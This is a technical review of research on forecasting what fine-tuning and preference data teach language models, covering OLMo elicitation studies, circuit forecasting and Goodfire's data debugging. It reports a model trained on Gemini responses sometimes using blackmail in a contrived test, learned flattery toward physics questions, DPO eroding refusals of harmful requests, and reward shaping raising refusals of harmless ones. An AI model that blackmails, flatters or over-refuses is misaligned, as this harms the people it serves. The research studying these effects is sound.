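The mid-trained model often goes off topic instead of answering, so low scores for a behaviour may only mean that it isn't acting as an assistant. Rosser and Lee tested this by starting its response with "Okay, ", a common opening for its reasoning, and separately by counting only its usable answers. Both changes brought its scores closer to the fine-tuned model's. A sizeable gap remained only for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that were also weaker after training on code. Starting the response with "Okay, " did not increase refusal.

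In another test, they took responses from the published fine-tuned OLMo, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had each model continue from there. They concluded that most of the behaviours were already present after mid-training, and that fine-tuning had taught refusal and validation.

OLMo's training data supports this view. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists about 6 billion tokens of instruction data and 8 billion tokens of reasoning traces in the mid-training mixture, which the developers included to prepare the model for fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee excluded examples longer than 8,192 tokens, so their fine-tuning set has at most about 205 million tokens. Before they started, the model had been trained on roughly 70 times as much text of this kind.

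To exclude the effects of mid-training, they repeated some experiments on the checkpoint from before it. This model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and the prefill didn't help. After four times as much training, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validation with 10% of the data removed. Training on a narrow slice of the data also fell further short of training on all of it. Both results are what one would expect if the earlier model had less of a persona to elicit.

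But filtering worked less well than the researchers had expected. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often also scored lower as assistants, so part of the improvement may be spurious.

Mid-training may not be necessary for elicitation. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned an older OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining. An automated judge compared the model's answers to general requests with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version. Before fine-tuning, the model won 4.7% of the comparisons. Training only on poems raised this to 21.9%, only on school mathematics to 30.3%, only on Python code to 10.4%, and only on chess games to 6.3%. Many kinds of narrow data can bring out general instruction following, but evidently not all.

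Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the model could already match responses to instructions before instruction tuning. The untuned model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction in 74.5% of cases, compared with 74.3% after tuning. It could therefore match responses to instructions before fine-tuning, but it rarely used this ability.

Elicitation therefore fits most of the OLMo behaviours well. Refusal instead seems to be taught by data that a filter can find. Validation of feelings also seems to be taught, but filtering did little to reduce it in the mid-trained model. Either many documents each teach it weakly, or all the scoring methods missed the documents responsible.

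### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Deleting attributed data may be the wrong test for a behaviour that the remaining data can sustain. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (2026) trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning set, paired with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the base model was trained on OLMo's original responses to the same prompts instead.

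The researchers then changed only the 734 prompts for which one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. When the prompts are deleted, the model apparently generalises from the remaining Gemini responses, whereas replacing the responses trains it to behave differently.

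A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on which model had written the responses. A single "Gemini persona" that training switches on or off would not explain all three results.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* shows the same contrast for examples chosen with EK-FAC. In four models, deleting the most influential 2.5% of the fine-tuning data or doubling its weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the models' behaviour substantially, and more than rewriting the responses in random examples did.

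The paper repeats the experiment for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B, using HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer answers:

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples most helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

EK-FAC found good places to intervene, but deleting the data it identified worked no better than deleting data at random. Refusal was hard to reduce by deleting data here, but not in Rosser and Lee's experiments, which removed at least four times as large a share of the data and got their best results with probes and the judge.

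### Limits of the small run

The mid-trained model gave usable answers 14.5% of the time, Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model 49%, and the published OLMo, fine-tuned on the full dataset, 98%. Their experiments therefore cover only the beginning of the change from text predictor to assistant, when fine-tuning may mostly elicit abilities the model already has. Training on a hundred times more data could teach specific habits that the small run did not, and a filter might find the data responsible.

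The study also measured only the model's answers. If fine-tuning elicits a persona, one would expect some internal direction or circuit for that persona to become more active, but Rosser and Lee did not look for one. Nadaf blocked emergent misalignment by removing persona directions during training, which makes such an internal change plausible, though for a different set of behaviours.

### Forecasting a change with no small cause

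A dataset can strengthen a mechanism without any small subset of the data being responsible. Scores from the finished model are then especially misleading. In the persona example, adding one training example at the start of training raises the rate of both-sides answers by about 0.05 percentage points, but adding it at the end raises the rate by only about 0.0002 points. An analyst who had only the finished model would therefore conclude that none of the data mattered.

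Adding up the effects calculated at the start gives a rise of 49 points for 1,000 examples, which happens to be almost exactly right. For 10,000 examples it gives an impossible 493 points, because the calculation leaves out the limit that the behaviour approaches. A forecast of an elicited change has to estimate that limit.

The prefill offers a way to do so with little compute. A forecaster can use it to put the untuned model into its assistant mode, measure m, and predict that fine-tuning will bring m to about the same level. This prediction would have been close for four of the seven OLMo behaviours, without any information about the dataset. It would have failed for refusal, which the prefill did not bring out.

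When almost any part of the data produces the effect, a forecaster can also train on a small random sample and measure m directly. This takes a short training run but requires no guess about which examples matter. The sample has to be random, because a forecaster who trained only on OLMo's coding problems would have correctly predicted the liberal lean but missed the refusals.

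## Predicting a circuit from the weights before fine-tuning

A forecaster who trains on a small random sample can also extrapolate from that run instead of measuring the result directly. Chen and colleagues do this in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, the most direct attempt to predict a tuned model's circuit from the untuned weights. They want to tune only the parts of a model that will matter for a task. Because fine-tuning changes the circuit, the untuned circuit is a poor guide to which parts those are, so they try to rank the parts before training by how important they will be in the tuned model.

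### A short run and an extrapolation

The forecast starts from a component's attribution-patching score and the gradient of that score. The score, E(θ) = δ(θ) · s(θ), is the product of the component's activation difference and the output's sensitivity. The gradient is S(θ) = ∇E(θ).

To find out which way training will push the weights, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model for one pass over a random 1% of the dataset, at 1% of the normal learning rate. Call the resulting change in the weights Δθ. They assume that full fine-tuning goes K times as far in the same direction, and estimate the final score as

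E(θ₀) + ½ [S(θ₀) + S(θ₀ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

This is the trapezoidal rule, which estimates how much the score changes along the line by averaging the score's slopes at the two ends and multiplying by the line's length.

Nobody knows K in advance, so the researchers draw ten random values, compute the forecast for each and average the results. They draw from 10–80 for tasks on which the untuned model scores near zero, and from 0–10 for tasks it can already partly do. S also contains a second derivative that would take a lot of computation, so they approximate it by the difference between the probing model's gradient and the untuned model's.

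### A worked example

Suppose a nearly idle head has δ = 0.1 and s = 0.05, so its score is 0.005. Suppose also that the probing run raises δ by 0.02 and s by 0.01, and that both keep growing in proportion to the distance.

With K = 50, δ reaches 1.1 and s reaches 0.55. By the product rule, one length of Δθ changes the score by 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 at the start of the line, and by 0.02 × 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.022 at the end. The average is 0.012, and the forecast is

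0.005 + 50 × 0.012 = 0.605.

This is exactly 1.1 × 0.55. A forecast from the starting slope alone gives 0.005 + 50 × 0.002 = 0.105, and the probing model's score is only 0.12 × 0.06 = 0.0072. The slope at the far end thus lets the method detect recruitment, which a first-order forecast mostly misses, but only if the probing run already moves the head in the right direction.

| K | Activation difference δ | Sensitivity s | Forecast score |
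|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.605 |
| 80 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 1.445 |

The forecast grows 32-fold between K = 10 and K = 80, so the method can't predict how strong a head will become unless K is known much more precisely. Ranks are easier to predict, but they can also change with K. A second head with a constant score of 0.5 would rank above this one at K = 10 and below it at K = 50.

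In the experiments, the ranks of the top components changed little with K. Even for those components, the term that depends on K was at least ten times the score in the untuned model, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the direction of the probing run rather than on the existing circuit.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation uses operators borrowed from quantum mechanics to prove that the slope after K equal steps is S(θ₀ + KΔθ). This is Taylor's theorem, and it holds if every step goes in the same direction. The proof does not show that training steps do this, and in general they don't.

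If a dataset has the gradient (−2, −2) in the earlier example, where the two weights have curvatures of 4 and 0.5, the first step moves both weights equally, but the finished run moves them by 0.5 and 4. No value of K reproduces these movements, because K scales them all by the same factor. A component that learns quickly and then stops will look too important compared with one that learns slowly for longer.

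The trapezoidal rule adds an error of its own. Suppose a head's score stays near 0 at first, climbs to 1 and levels off. The slope is close to zero at both ends, so the formula predicts almost no change. Chen and colleagues argue that the slope usually rises or falls steadily during tuning, so the errors go in the same direction for all components and hardly affect the ranking. That argument doesn't apply to this example, because the slope rises and then falls.

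One could get the same quantity more simply by loading the weights θ₀ + KΔθ into the model and running attribution patching on it, because the slopes along a straight line add up exactly to the difference between the scores at its ends. In the worked example, attribution patching would multiply 1.1 by 0.55. The formula already needs gradients at those weights, so the direct measurement should take no more computation.

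The paper does not report this comparison. It argues in an appendix that scores from the probing model can't replace those from the tuned model, because activation differences don't change linearly with the weights. But where the line ends at the same weights, this nonlinearity causes error only in the trapezoidal rule, not in the direct measurement.

At every circuit size tested, the approximate second derivative gave circuits closer to those of the fine-tuned model than the exact second derivative did. This suggests that the method's success doesn't come entirely from its derivation.

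### How far the extrapolation goes

If the size of a training step is proportional to the learning rate and all steps point the same way, training on 1% of the data at 1% of the rate moves the weights about a ten-thousandth as far as a full pass. Multiplying that change by 80 brings it to 0.8% of one pass, and the actual fine-tuning lasts three passes. Real training steps partly cancel out, so the fine-tuned model is closer to the extrapolated weights than this estimate implies, but those weights probably still resemble a model early in fine-tuning more than a finished one.

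By the same count, training on that 1% of the data at the normal learning rate would move the weights about as far as K = 100. One could then measure the circuit directly, without extrapolating. The paper's "probing" method measures the circuit after the slow run, when the weights have hardly moved, so it is a weak baseline.

The researchers tested different probing runs, but only as starting points for extrapolation. On the name-completion task, the forecast improved as they cut the sample from 20% of the data to 1% (60 examples), but with only one or two examples it became erratic and worse on average. Lower learning rates and fewer passes also helped. Chen and colleagues say this is because a small Δθ leaves more freedom to explore different distances. But doubling Δθ and halving K gives the same weights, so a large Δθ should hurt the forecast only if its direction is worse or K isn't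 reduced to match.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a program could verify. The weights followed a curved path, but their movement along its main direction grew almost linearly with the number of steps. Extrapolating this movement linearly from the first 15–20% of training gave about the same accuracy on the training benchmark as the full run.

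Extrapolating too far could leave a model less accurate than it was before training. Wei and colleagues used the first 50 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model to predict its later weights. Accuracy was 86.2% with the weights predicted for step 400 but 22.7% with those for step 1,000, compared with 73.9% before training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern when extrapolating from two checkpoints. Moderate extrapolation helped, but going further did harm because it magnified errors in the estimated slope.

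Both studies measured accuracy and did not examine circuits. Wei and colleagues fitted their line to at least 50 checkpoints, which averages out noise, whereas Δθ is the difference between two sets of weights.

### Accuracy after tuning the selected parts

Chen and colleagues mostly evaluate the forecast by using it to decide what to train. In one version, they rank individual weights, which they call neurons, and train only the top 20%. In the other, they rank whole weight matrices and give the more important ones larger LoRA adapters. The adapter ranks range from 1 to 32 and average 8. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic with numbers of two to five digits.

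| Basis for choosing the parts | Individual weights | Weight matrices |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.66% | 71.83% |
| Random | 43.77% | 76.41% |
| Untuned model | 55.83% | 83.52% |
| Probing model | 87.16% | 99.60% |
| Extrapolated forecast | 98.79% | 100.00% |

The forecast picks useful parts of the model to train. On Boolean logic, training the individual weights it picked gave a score of 98.51%, compared with 87.49% using the untuned model's ranking and 88.31% using a random choice. On language understanding, the differences were small.

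Full fine-tuning scored 15.66%, about what guessing would give on questions with seven options, so that run evidently failed. Training a random fifth of the weights did much better. Chen and colleagues had already suggested in *Navigating by Old Maps* that training fewer parameters may make optimisation easier. Some of the reported scores also look odd. The language-understanding scores for the forecast differ by exactly ten points between two tables, and the probing model's 87.16% also appears as the result of a different localisation method, FLU.

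The closest competing method was CircuitLoRA, at 98.60%. As originally published by Wang, Hu and colleagues, it needs a finished fine-tuning run to choose which layers get larger adapters. The forecast did about as well without such a run.

High accuracy doesn't show that the forecast found the parts the finished model relies on. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that a successful edit at a chosen place does not establish that the place was necessary or the best one. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch used probes to find 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and optimised an edit to those heads. The edit made the answers about as truthful as tuning the output matrices of all the heads did. But optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they edited single heads chosen at random,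 five of the 24 they tried also worked as well.

The arithmetic results are better than that. The forecast beat a random choice by a wide margin, so the ranking must contain information about where training is effective. Those places could still differ from where the mechanism ends up, particularly when the researchers freeze everything else and so force the mechanism to form in the parts they selected.

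### Harder problems and larger models

Chen and colleagues made the arithmetic harder by using numbers of up to seven digits and problems with up to six operations. Accuracy fell steeply when they selected parts with the untuned or the probing model, and much less when they used the forecast. They attribute this to the larger weight changes that hard tasks require, which leave the early circuits more out of date.

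Longer numbers don't necessarily make these problems much harder, though. The options for 80 + 29 include "#####", "dnfidlg" and 54942. The wrong options for a sum of two seven-digit numbers include "apple" and numbers of the wrong order of magnitude. A model could get many of the questions right with a rough estimate.

The researchers also tested LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B on problems with five and six operations. The forecast again led to the best accuracy. The time to rank the parts grew faster than model size, but the total time, including fine-tuning, remained among the lowest of the methods compared. They report only accuracy and time for these larger models, so the evidence that the forecast resembles the tuned circuit comes from Mistral-7B alone.

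### Overlap with the tuned circuit

To test that resemblance, the researchers fine-tuned all of Mistral-7B on four tasks until it answered every question correctly, then compared the 50 components with the largest effects against the forecast. They also ran each predicted circuit alone and measured the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of the tuned model's circuit. A divergence of zero means the probabilities are identical. The table gives the results for weight matrices.

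| Task | Overlap: untuned | Overlap: probing | Overlap: forecast | KL: untuned | KL: probing | KL: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated patterns | 22% | 18% | 28% | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Pronouns | 18% | 22% | 36% | 1.57 | 2.23 | 1.31 |
| Names | 20% | 22% | 32% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| Code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% | 1.31 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

The forecast did best on every task and both measures, but the gain was modest. It correctly named 14 to 18 of the 50 components, compared with 9 to 12 when assuming that nothing would change. (Two random lists of 50 would share fewer than one on average, since the model has roughly 4,000 such matrices.) For individual weights, the overlap was 30–34% with the forecast and 20–26% with the untuned model.

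The probing model did no better than the untuned one on overlap, but using it to choose which weights to train raised arithmetic accuracy from 55.83% to 87.16%. The tasks differ, so these results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that accuracy can rise substantially with little or no improvement in predicting the circuit.

An overlap of 100% is an unrealistic target because circuit discovery is noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts and extracted a new circuit from the same model each time. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit, was 0.561. For two lists of equal length, this is an overlap of about 72%. Méloux and colleagues studied connections in smaller models, so 72% is only a rough guide to the highest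 overlap to expect here. The overlap between two Mistral models tuned on the same data with different seeds would be a better guide.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the forecast varied when they changed the probing sample, the seeds and the values of K. The rankings of the top 50 components had correlations of at least 0.83, so the forecast is repeatable, but this does not show that it is accurate.

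The top-50 measure also gives equal weight to components whose importance varies widely. By the forecast's own scores, ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect of the top 1,000. A forecast could miss most of the list but find the components that matter, or find most of the list but miss those components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports a similar result from comparing two versions of attribution patching. One version reproduced the model's behaviour better because it scored the few critical connections correctly, although its overall ranking was no more accurate. The lower KL divergences are therefore useful additional evidence.

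A more serious problem is how the researchers chose K. They tried values from 0 to 100, compared each forecast with the fully tuned model, and kept the range with the highest overlap. At least three of the four tasks in the table were part of this search, so the forecasts probably benefited from information that is available only after training. The effect may be moderate, since on Boolean logic the overlap was 24% with K = 15.3 and 34% with K = 58.5.

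Even the standard of comparison is doubtful for arithmetic. Chen and colleagues justify using the fully tuned model as the standard partly by its satisfactory accuracy, but in their comparison of individual weights, full fine-tuning on arithmetic scored close to chance.

They also trained a small network to predict K from the untuned model's activations. With activations from a middle or late layer, the overlap was 30–34%, about the same as averaging over ten values. But the network was trained to predict overlap with tuned models, so someone has to fine-tune models before it can be used. The relation between K and initial accuracy is easier to apply because anyone can measure initial accuracy before training. A prospective test would use this relation to set K for new tasks and record the forecasts before training the models.

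### Other prompts, longer answers and single examples

The method forecasts which components will matter for the task in the training data. A developer who wants to know whether customer-service transcripts will strengthen flattery needs a forecast for prompts outside that task. In principle, one could use the formula for this by getting Δθ from the transcripts and computing E and S on prompts that invite flattery, but Chen and colleagues did not try it. They measured the tuned models' general abilities, which declined less than with other selection methods, but did not forecast that decline.

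Every answer in these experiments is also a single token, such as a name, "True" or an option letter, so the researchers had a clear output to explain with attribution patching. Flattery takes more than one word. A longer answer requires a separate pass through the network for each token, and different components may matter in each pass. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave open how to combine the passes into one mechanism.

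The experiments also pair each task with only one kind of training data, so they can't show whether the forecast would distinguish two datasets that strengthen the same circuit by different amounts. Uncertainty about K makes such datasets harder to compare, because if K depends on the dataset, a larger predicted change could just reflect a larger K.

The forecast also does not identify which examples are responsible for a change, because Δθ combines the effects of all the examples in the probing run. One could split Δθ into a contribution from each example, as influence methods do, but the run uses only 1% of the dataset. Scoring the other 99% would require computing their gradients too.

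## Predicting what preference data will teach a model

Chen and colleagues predicted which parts of a model would matter for a single task with one-token answers. The effects of preference data are more complicated, because one dataset can change a model's formatting, tone and safety at once. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict these changes by comparing the preferred responses in a dataset with the rejected ones. The work comes from Goodfire, which calls the method "predictive data debugging".

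Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the open data that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to train OLMo 3. The researchers first trained Llama with SFT on Dolci's 2.15 million example responses. They then predicted what this SFT model would learn from the next stage, DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs.

### From preference pairs to a forecast

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the SFT model's activations (at layer 24 according to the main text, layer 20 according to the appendix). Many of its about 65,000 features are too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts. This gave 814 feature clusters, each of which should represent one concept.

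They then run both responses in every pair through the autoencoder. Let c be the share of the chosen response's tokens on which a feature fires, and r the same share for the rejected response. The feature scores +1 if only c exceeds 1%, −1 if only r does, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score u for a cluster is the average score of the cluster's features, so it lies between −1 and 1.

A dataset can reward a concept in one context and penalise it in another. Refusal is a good answer to a request for a bomb recipe and a bad one to a request for a bread recipe. The researchers therefore sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. (Sorting by u would guarantee large differences between the groups.) For each group and each feature cluster, they compute

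Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it).

Subtracting the outside average removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer than rejected ones. A positive Δ predicts that DPO will amplify the concept in responses of that kind, and a negative Δ predicts suppression.

With 512 groups and 814 clusters, there are over 400,000 values of Δ, and some will be large by chance. The researchers recompute each Δ on two halves of the data and keep it only if the signs match. Pure noise would pass this check half the time, so it helps that they also rank the results by the smaller of the two effects. Each Δ also has a z-score, but Goodfire warns in its public viewer for the data that these scores are inflated and useful only for ranking.

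Another version of the method starts from the prompts. It groups features that fire on the same prompts, picks the pairs whose prompts express a concept most strongly, and compares their chosen responses with their rejected ones. This can reveal, for instance, that the dataset rewards flattery specifically when a user asks about physics.

### Refusal, from preference gap to measured change

Goodfire's June 2026 announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, quotes a prompt from Dolci that is set in "the fictional world of Cyberia", where a rogue AI has to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

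Suppose a cluster contains ten features that fire on refusals. If six of them pass the threshold only in the rejected response and one only in the chosen response, the pair's score is u = (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If u averages −0.30 over pairs that present harmful requests as fiction and −0.02 over the rest of the dataset, then Δ = −0.28, and the forecast is that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

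These scores are invented, but the method did correctly flag refusal as a concept that DPO on Dolci would change. Llama's rate of harmful responses across a set of safety tests rose from 15.7% after SFT to 21.7% after DPO. When a user asked how a character in a thriller might make a Glock fully automatic, the SFT model refused and the DPO model tried to help.

The forecast was correct about the direction of the change, but a developer could not have worked out the rise of six percentage points from a Δ of −0.28 alone. Predicting the size of a change in behaviour would require calibrating Δ on earlier training runs. Goodfire also had reason to expect this result, since its earlier study had found that DPO weakened refusals in OLMo 2.

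### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the forecasts more broadly, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the SFT model and the DPO model. They measured how much each feature cluster's activity differed between the two sets of responses, and compared this with the gap between chosen and rejected responses in the data. The R² was 0.9, but only 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. They attribute the lower figure to the rarity of many prompt clusters, which cover only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

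The forecast uses only the dataset and the model before DPO, and the researchers checked it against a full training run on data that developers use. It beats the two simplest baselines, which predict no change or the same change for every concept, because neither accounts for some clusters changing more than others.

However, the text doesn't state how many of the 814 clusters the R² covers, and a few large changes can make it high. Suppose that 5 of 100 clusters change by exactly the predicted amount, 1. For the other 95, the predicted and actual changes are unrelated and scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The R² is then about 0.91, although the forecast is useless for 95% of the clusters. If the R² is a squared correlation, as the description suggests, it would also be just as high if every forecast were ten times too large.

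Bhalla and colleagues report no comparison between their forecast and a list of DPO's usual effects. If DPO tends to make responses longer and more heavily formatted whatever the dataset, such a list might already predict the largest changes. They also don't compare their forecast with simple counts of links or bold text, or with the predictions of a language model that has read a sample of the pairs. Training on Dolci with all the labels swapped would be a strong test, because the method's predictions would reverse while the list's would stay the same.

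Goodfire presents the R² of 0.9 as its accuracy in predicting behaviours and omits the 0.58. It has a financial interest in the result because it is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for developers. Ai2 (2026) has published a favourable account that describes Goodfire's experiments but doesn't replicate them. Ai2 has its own interest, since it uses the work to show the value of releasing training data and checkpoints. It is more cautious on one point, saying that Goodfire traced "part" of the decline in safety to particular examples.

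### Four odd lessons in the OLMo data

The prompt version revealed four narrow behaviours that few developers would think to test for. In one cluster of Dolci prompts, users ask for comic fan fiction in which characters bathe in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen response contains the scene, and the rejected one is a polite refusal. In another cluster, users ask for resources on sensitive topics, and the chosen responses include many links. A third cluster rewards the model for praising people who ask confused questions about physics, and a fourth seems to teach it to recognise AI benchmarks from their descriptions.

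The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each behaviour and tried to prevent it by removing data or by reward shaping, which changes how much each pair counts in training. The table gives the result for the strongest reward shaping they tried.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | DPO on filtered data | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
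| Correctly named benchmarks | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | not reported |
| Praise for physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |

All four behaviours increased, as predicted. The physics result is the most impressive, because general tests of sycophancy showed little change after DPO. But the researchers selected these four behaviours as especially interesting or egregious, so the results don't show how often such predictions come true.

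The attempts to fix the behaviours were much less successful. Removing the benchmark cluster or the fan-fiction cluster didn't help. To reduce the invented links, the researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained web addresses, but the model still invented 354 links. So a cluster can correctly predict a change without being necessary for it. This weakens Goodfire's claim that the method traces each behaviour to the data responsible.

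Bhalla and colleagues found a likely explanation for the fan fiction in OLMo's SFT data. They adapted their method to unpaired examples and found a substantially larger cluster of the same stories there. The model had therefore learned the genre before DPO, and other preference pairs that reward compliance with odd requests may have been enough to elicit it.

Goodfire also cites a test in which researchers altered about 5% of both the SFT and the DPO data so that the responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then brought up goblins in about half its answers, and several changes to the DPO stage greatly reduced this. But the researchers had already built a goblin direction from separate examples written for the purpose, so the experiment is a better test of the remedies than of whether the method would have found the goblins if the researchers hadn't known to look for them.

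### Restoring refusals

Refusals were easier to repair. The researchers took the difference between the SFT model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts as a refusal direction. They projected both responses in each pair onto it and dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one.

Reward shaping keeps every pair but adds an offset to the DPO loss:

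L = −log σ(βD + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)).

D is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, β is DPO's scaling factor, σ is the logistic function, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the standardised refusal scores of the two responses. D is zero at the start of training, so without the offset every pair would have a weight of 0.5. The researchers made λ negative. With λ = −2, a pair whose chosen response scores 1.5 lower on refusal than the rejected one gets an offset of +3, which cuts its weight to 0.05. A pair whose chosen response scores 1.5 higher gets a weight of 0.95. The model therefore learns little from pairs that favour compliance over refusal and nearly twice as much as usual from pairs that favour refusal.

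| Model | Harmful responses after SFT | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. Both remedies kept most or all of DPO's gains on reasoning tests, but reward shaping made the models refuse more harmless requests. Llama answered 88.8% of harmless requests after SFT, 98.8% after ordinary DPO, 96.0% after DPO on the filtered data and 84.4% after DPO with reward shaping. Reward shaping left three of the four models less helpful on harmless requests than they had been before DPO, while filtering did so for none of them.

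The table shows the best of several settings for the two smaller models. The researchers tried only one filter on each of the larger models, so a lucky choice of setting can't explain those results. They don't report what removing a random 5% would have done.

### Filtering or swapping 30,000 pairs in OLMo 2

In its earlier study of OLMo 2, Goodfire looked for the data that had caused a change it had already observed: the model had started complying with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. Goodfire built a direction from 150 such requests. Adding it to the SFT model's activations made that model comply too, but only when the formatting instruction was present, so the direction seems to capture this specific behaviour and not harmfulness in general.

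The highest pairs in their ranking were ones in which the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest pairs had the opposite pattern, so the dataset was teaching both compliance and refusal. The top five included requests for comic stories with explicit descriptions of well-known characters, much like the fan fiction later found in Dolci.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels instead, so that the model learned to prefer the refusals, cut it by 78% but slightly reduced performance on school mathematics. It makes sense that swapping works better, since it adds a push towards refusal as well as removing the push towards compliance.

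Goodfire compared the direction with LESS, a gradient-based influence method, and with a language model that scored how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. Both alternatives did better than the direction when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but the direction did best with 30,000 pairs, whether the researchers removed or swapped them.

Scoring the dataset with the direction cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge, but this excludes the cost of building the direction. To find the 150 requests, the researchers tested 8,000 prompts with and without the extra instruction, on both models, 100 times each. Having a language model score the resulting 3.2 million responses would have cost roughly $2,000 at the judge's price per response. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the judge didn't need them.

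Another experiment dropped every pair that included a response from one of the four most suspect of the 20 language models that wrote the responses. This reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%. If each model had contributed equally, it would also have removed about 37% of the dataset, whereas the 30,000 pairs made up only 8%, so part of the larger effect may come from training on less data.

Refusal responded to filtering in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Rosser and Lee's experiments with SFT data, where most other behaviours did not. The relevant data is unusually easy to find because many preference pairs directly contrast a refusal with a compliant answer.

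### Why pairs may be easier to forecast

Preference data has an advantage that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose the untuned model writes both responses to a prompt, and the log-odds that a rater prefers one of them equal the difference in their rewards r. Let m be any measurable property of a response, such as a feature's activity. If the preferences are weak, then

average m of chosen responses − average m of rejected responses ≈ Cov(m, r).

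DPO aims for a model that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), up to a constant. For a small change, this shifts the average of m by

Cov(m, r) / β.

The predicted change is therefore the preference gap divided by β. Since β is the same for every feature, a plot of changes against gaps would be a straight line. This holds for any property that correlates with the reward, including ones that no rater cared about. This may be why stopping a model from learning one property often affects how much it learns others. When Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama not to learn one kind of formatting, such as bold text or tables, the other kinds usually became less common too.

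Real preference data only approximates these conditions. Other models wrote Dolci's responses, many of its preferences are strong, and training may stop before it reaches the optimum. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the dataset, and the R² of 0.9 comes from Dolci's own prompts. A developer who wants to know how preference data about cooking will affect medical advice can't infer this from the preference gap alone.

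In a preference pair, much of what the two responses share, such as the topic, cancels out. SFT data has no rejected response to compare with. If an SFT response is polite, contains a table and discusses physics, its features alone don't show which of these the model still has to learn. The projection difference solves this by comparing the response with the model's own, which has to be generated first.

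DPO may also be easier to forecast because it changes the model less, and first-order forecasts work best for small changes. In the experiments with planted traits, the learning rate for SFT was 200 times the rate for DPO, and SFT ran for two passes over a much larger dataset. DPO also starts from a working assistant. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, SFT had to create an assistant from a model that often wandered off topic, and almost any data brought out much of the same behaviour. These explanations are plausible but untested. Bhalla and colleagues report no R² for their SFT version, and Goodfire lists SFT among the stages it wants to extend the method to.

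### Does a change in features mean a change in mechanism?

A feature can become more active just because the model writes different text. After DPO, Llama produces more links, so features that represent links activate more often. Even a frozen model would show this increase if it processed the SFT model's responses and then the DPO model's. The paper doesn't specify whether the SFT model processed both sets of responses or each model processed its own. If the SFT model processed both, the R² of 0.9 describes how the text changed and doesn't directly measure changes inside the DPO model.

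To separate the two, researchers could give both models the same text and compare their activations. A feature's contribution depends on both its activity and its effect on the output, so they would then have to switch features off to test whether that effect had changed.

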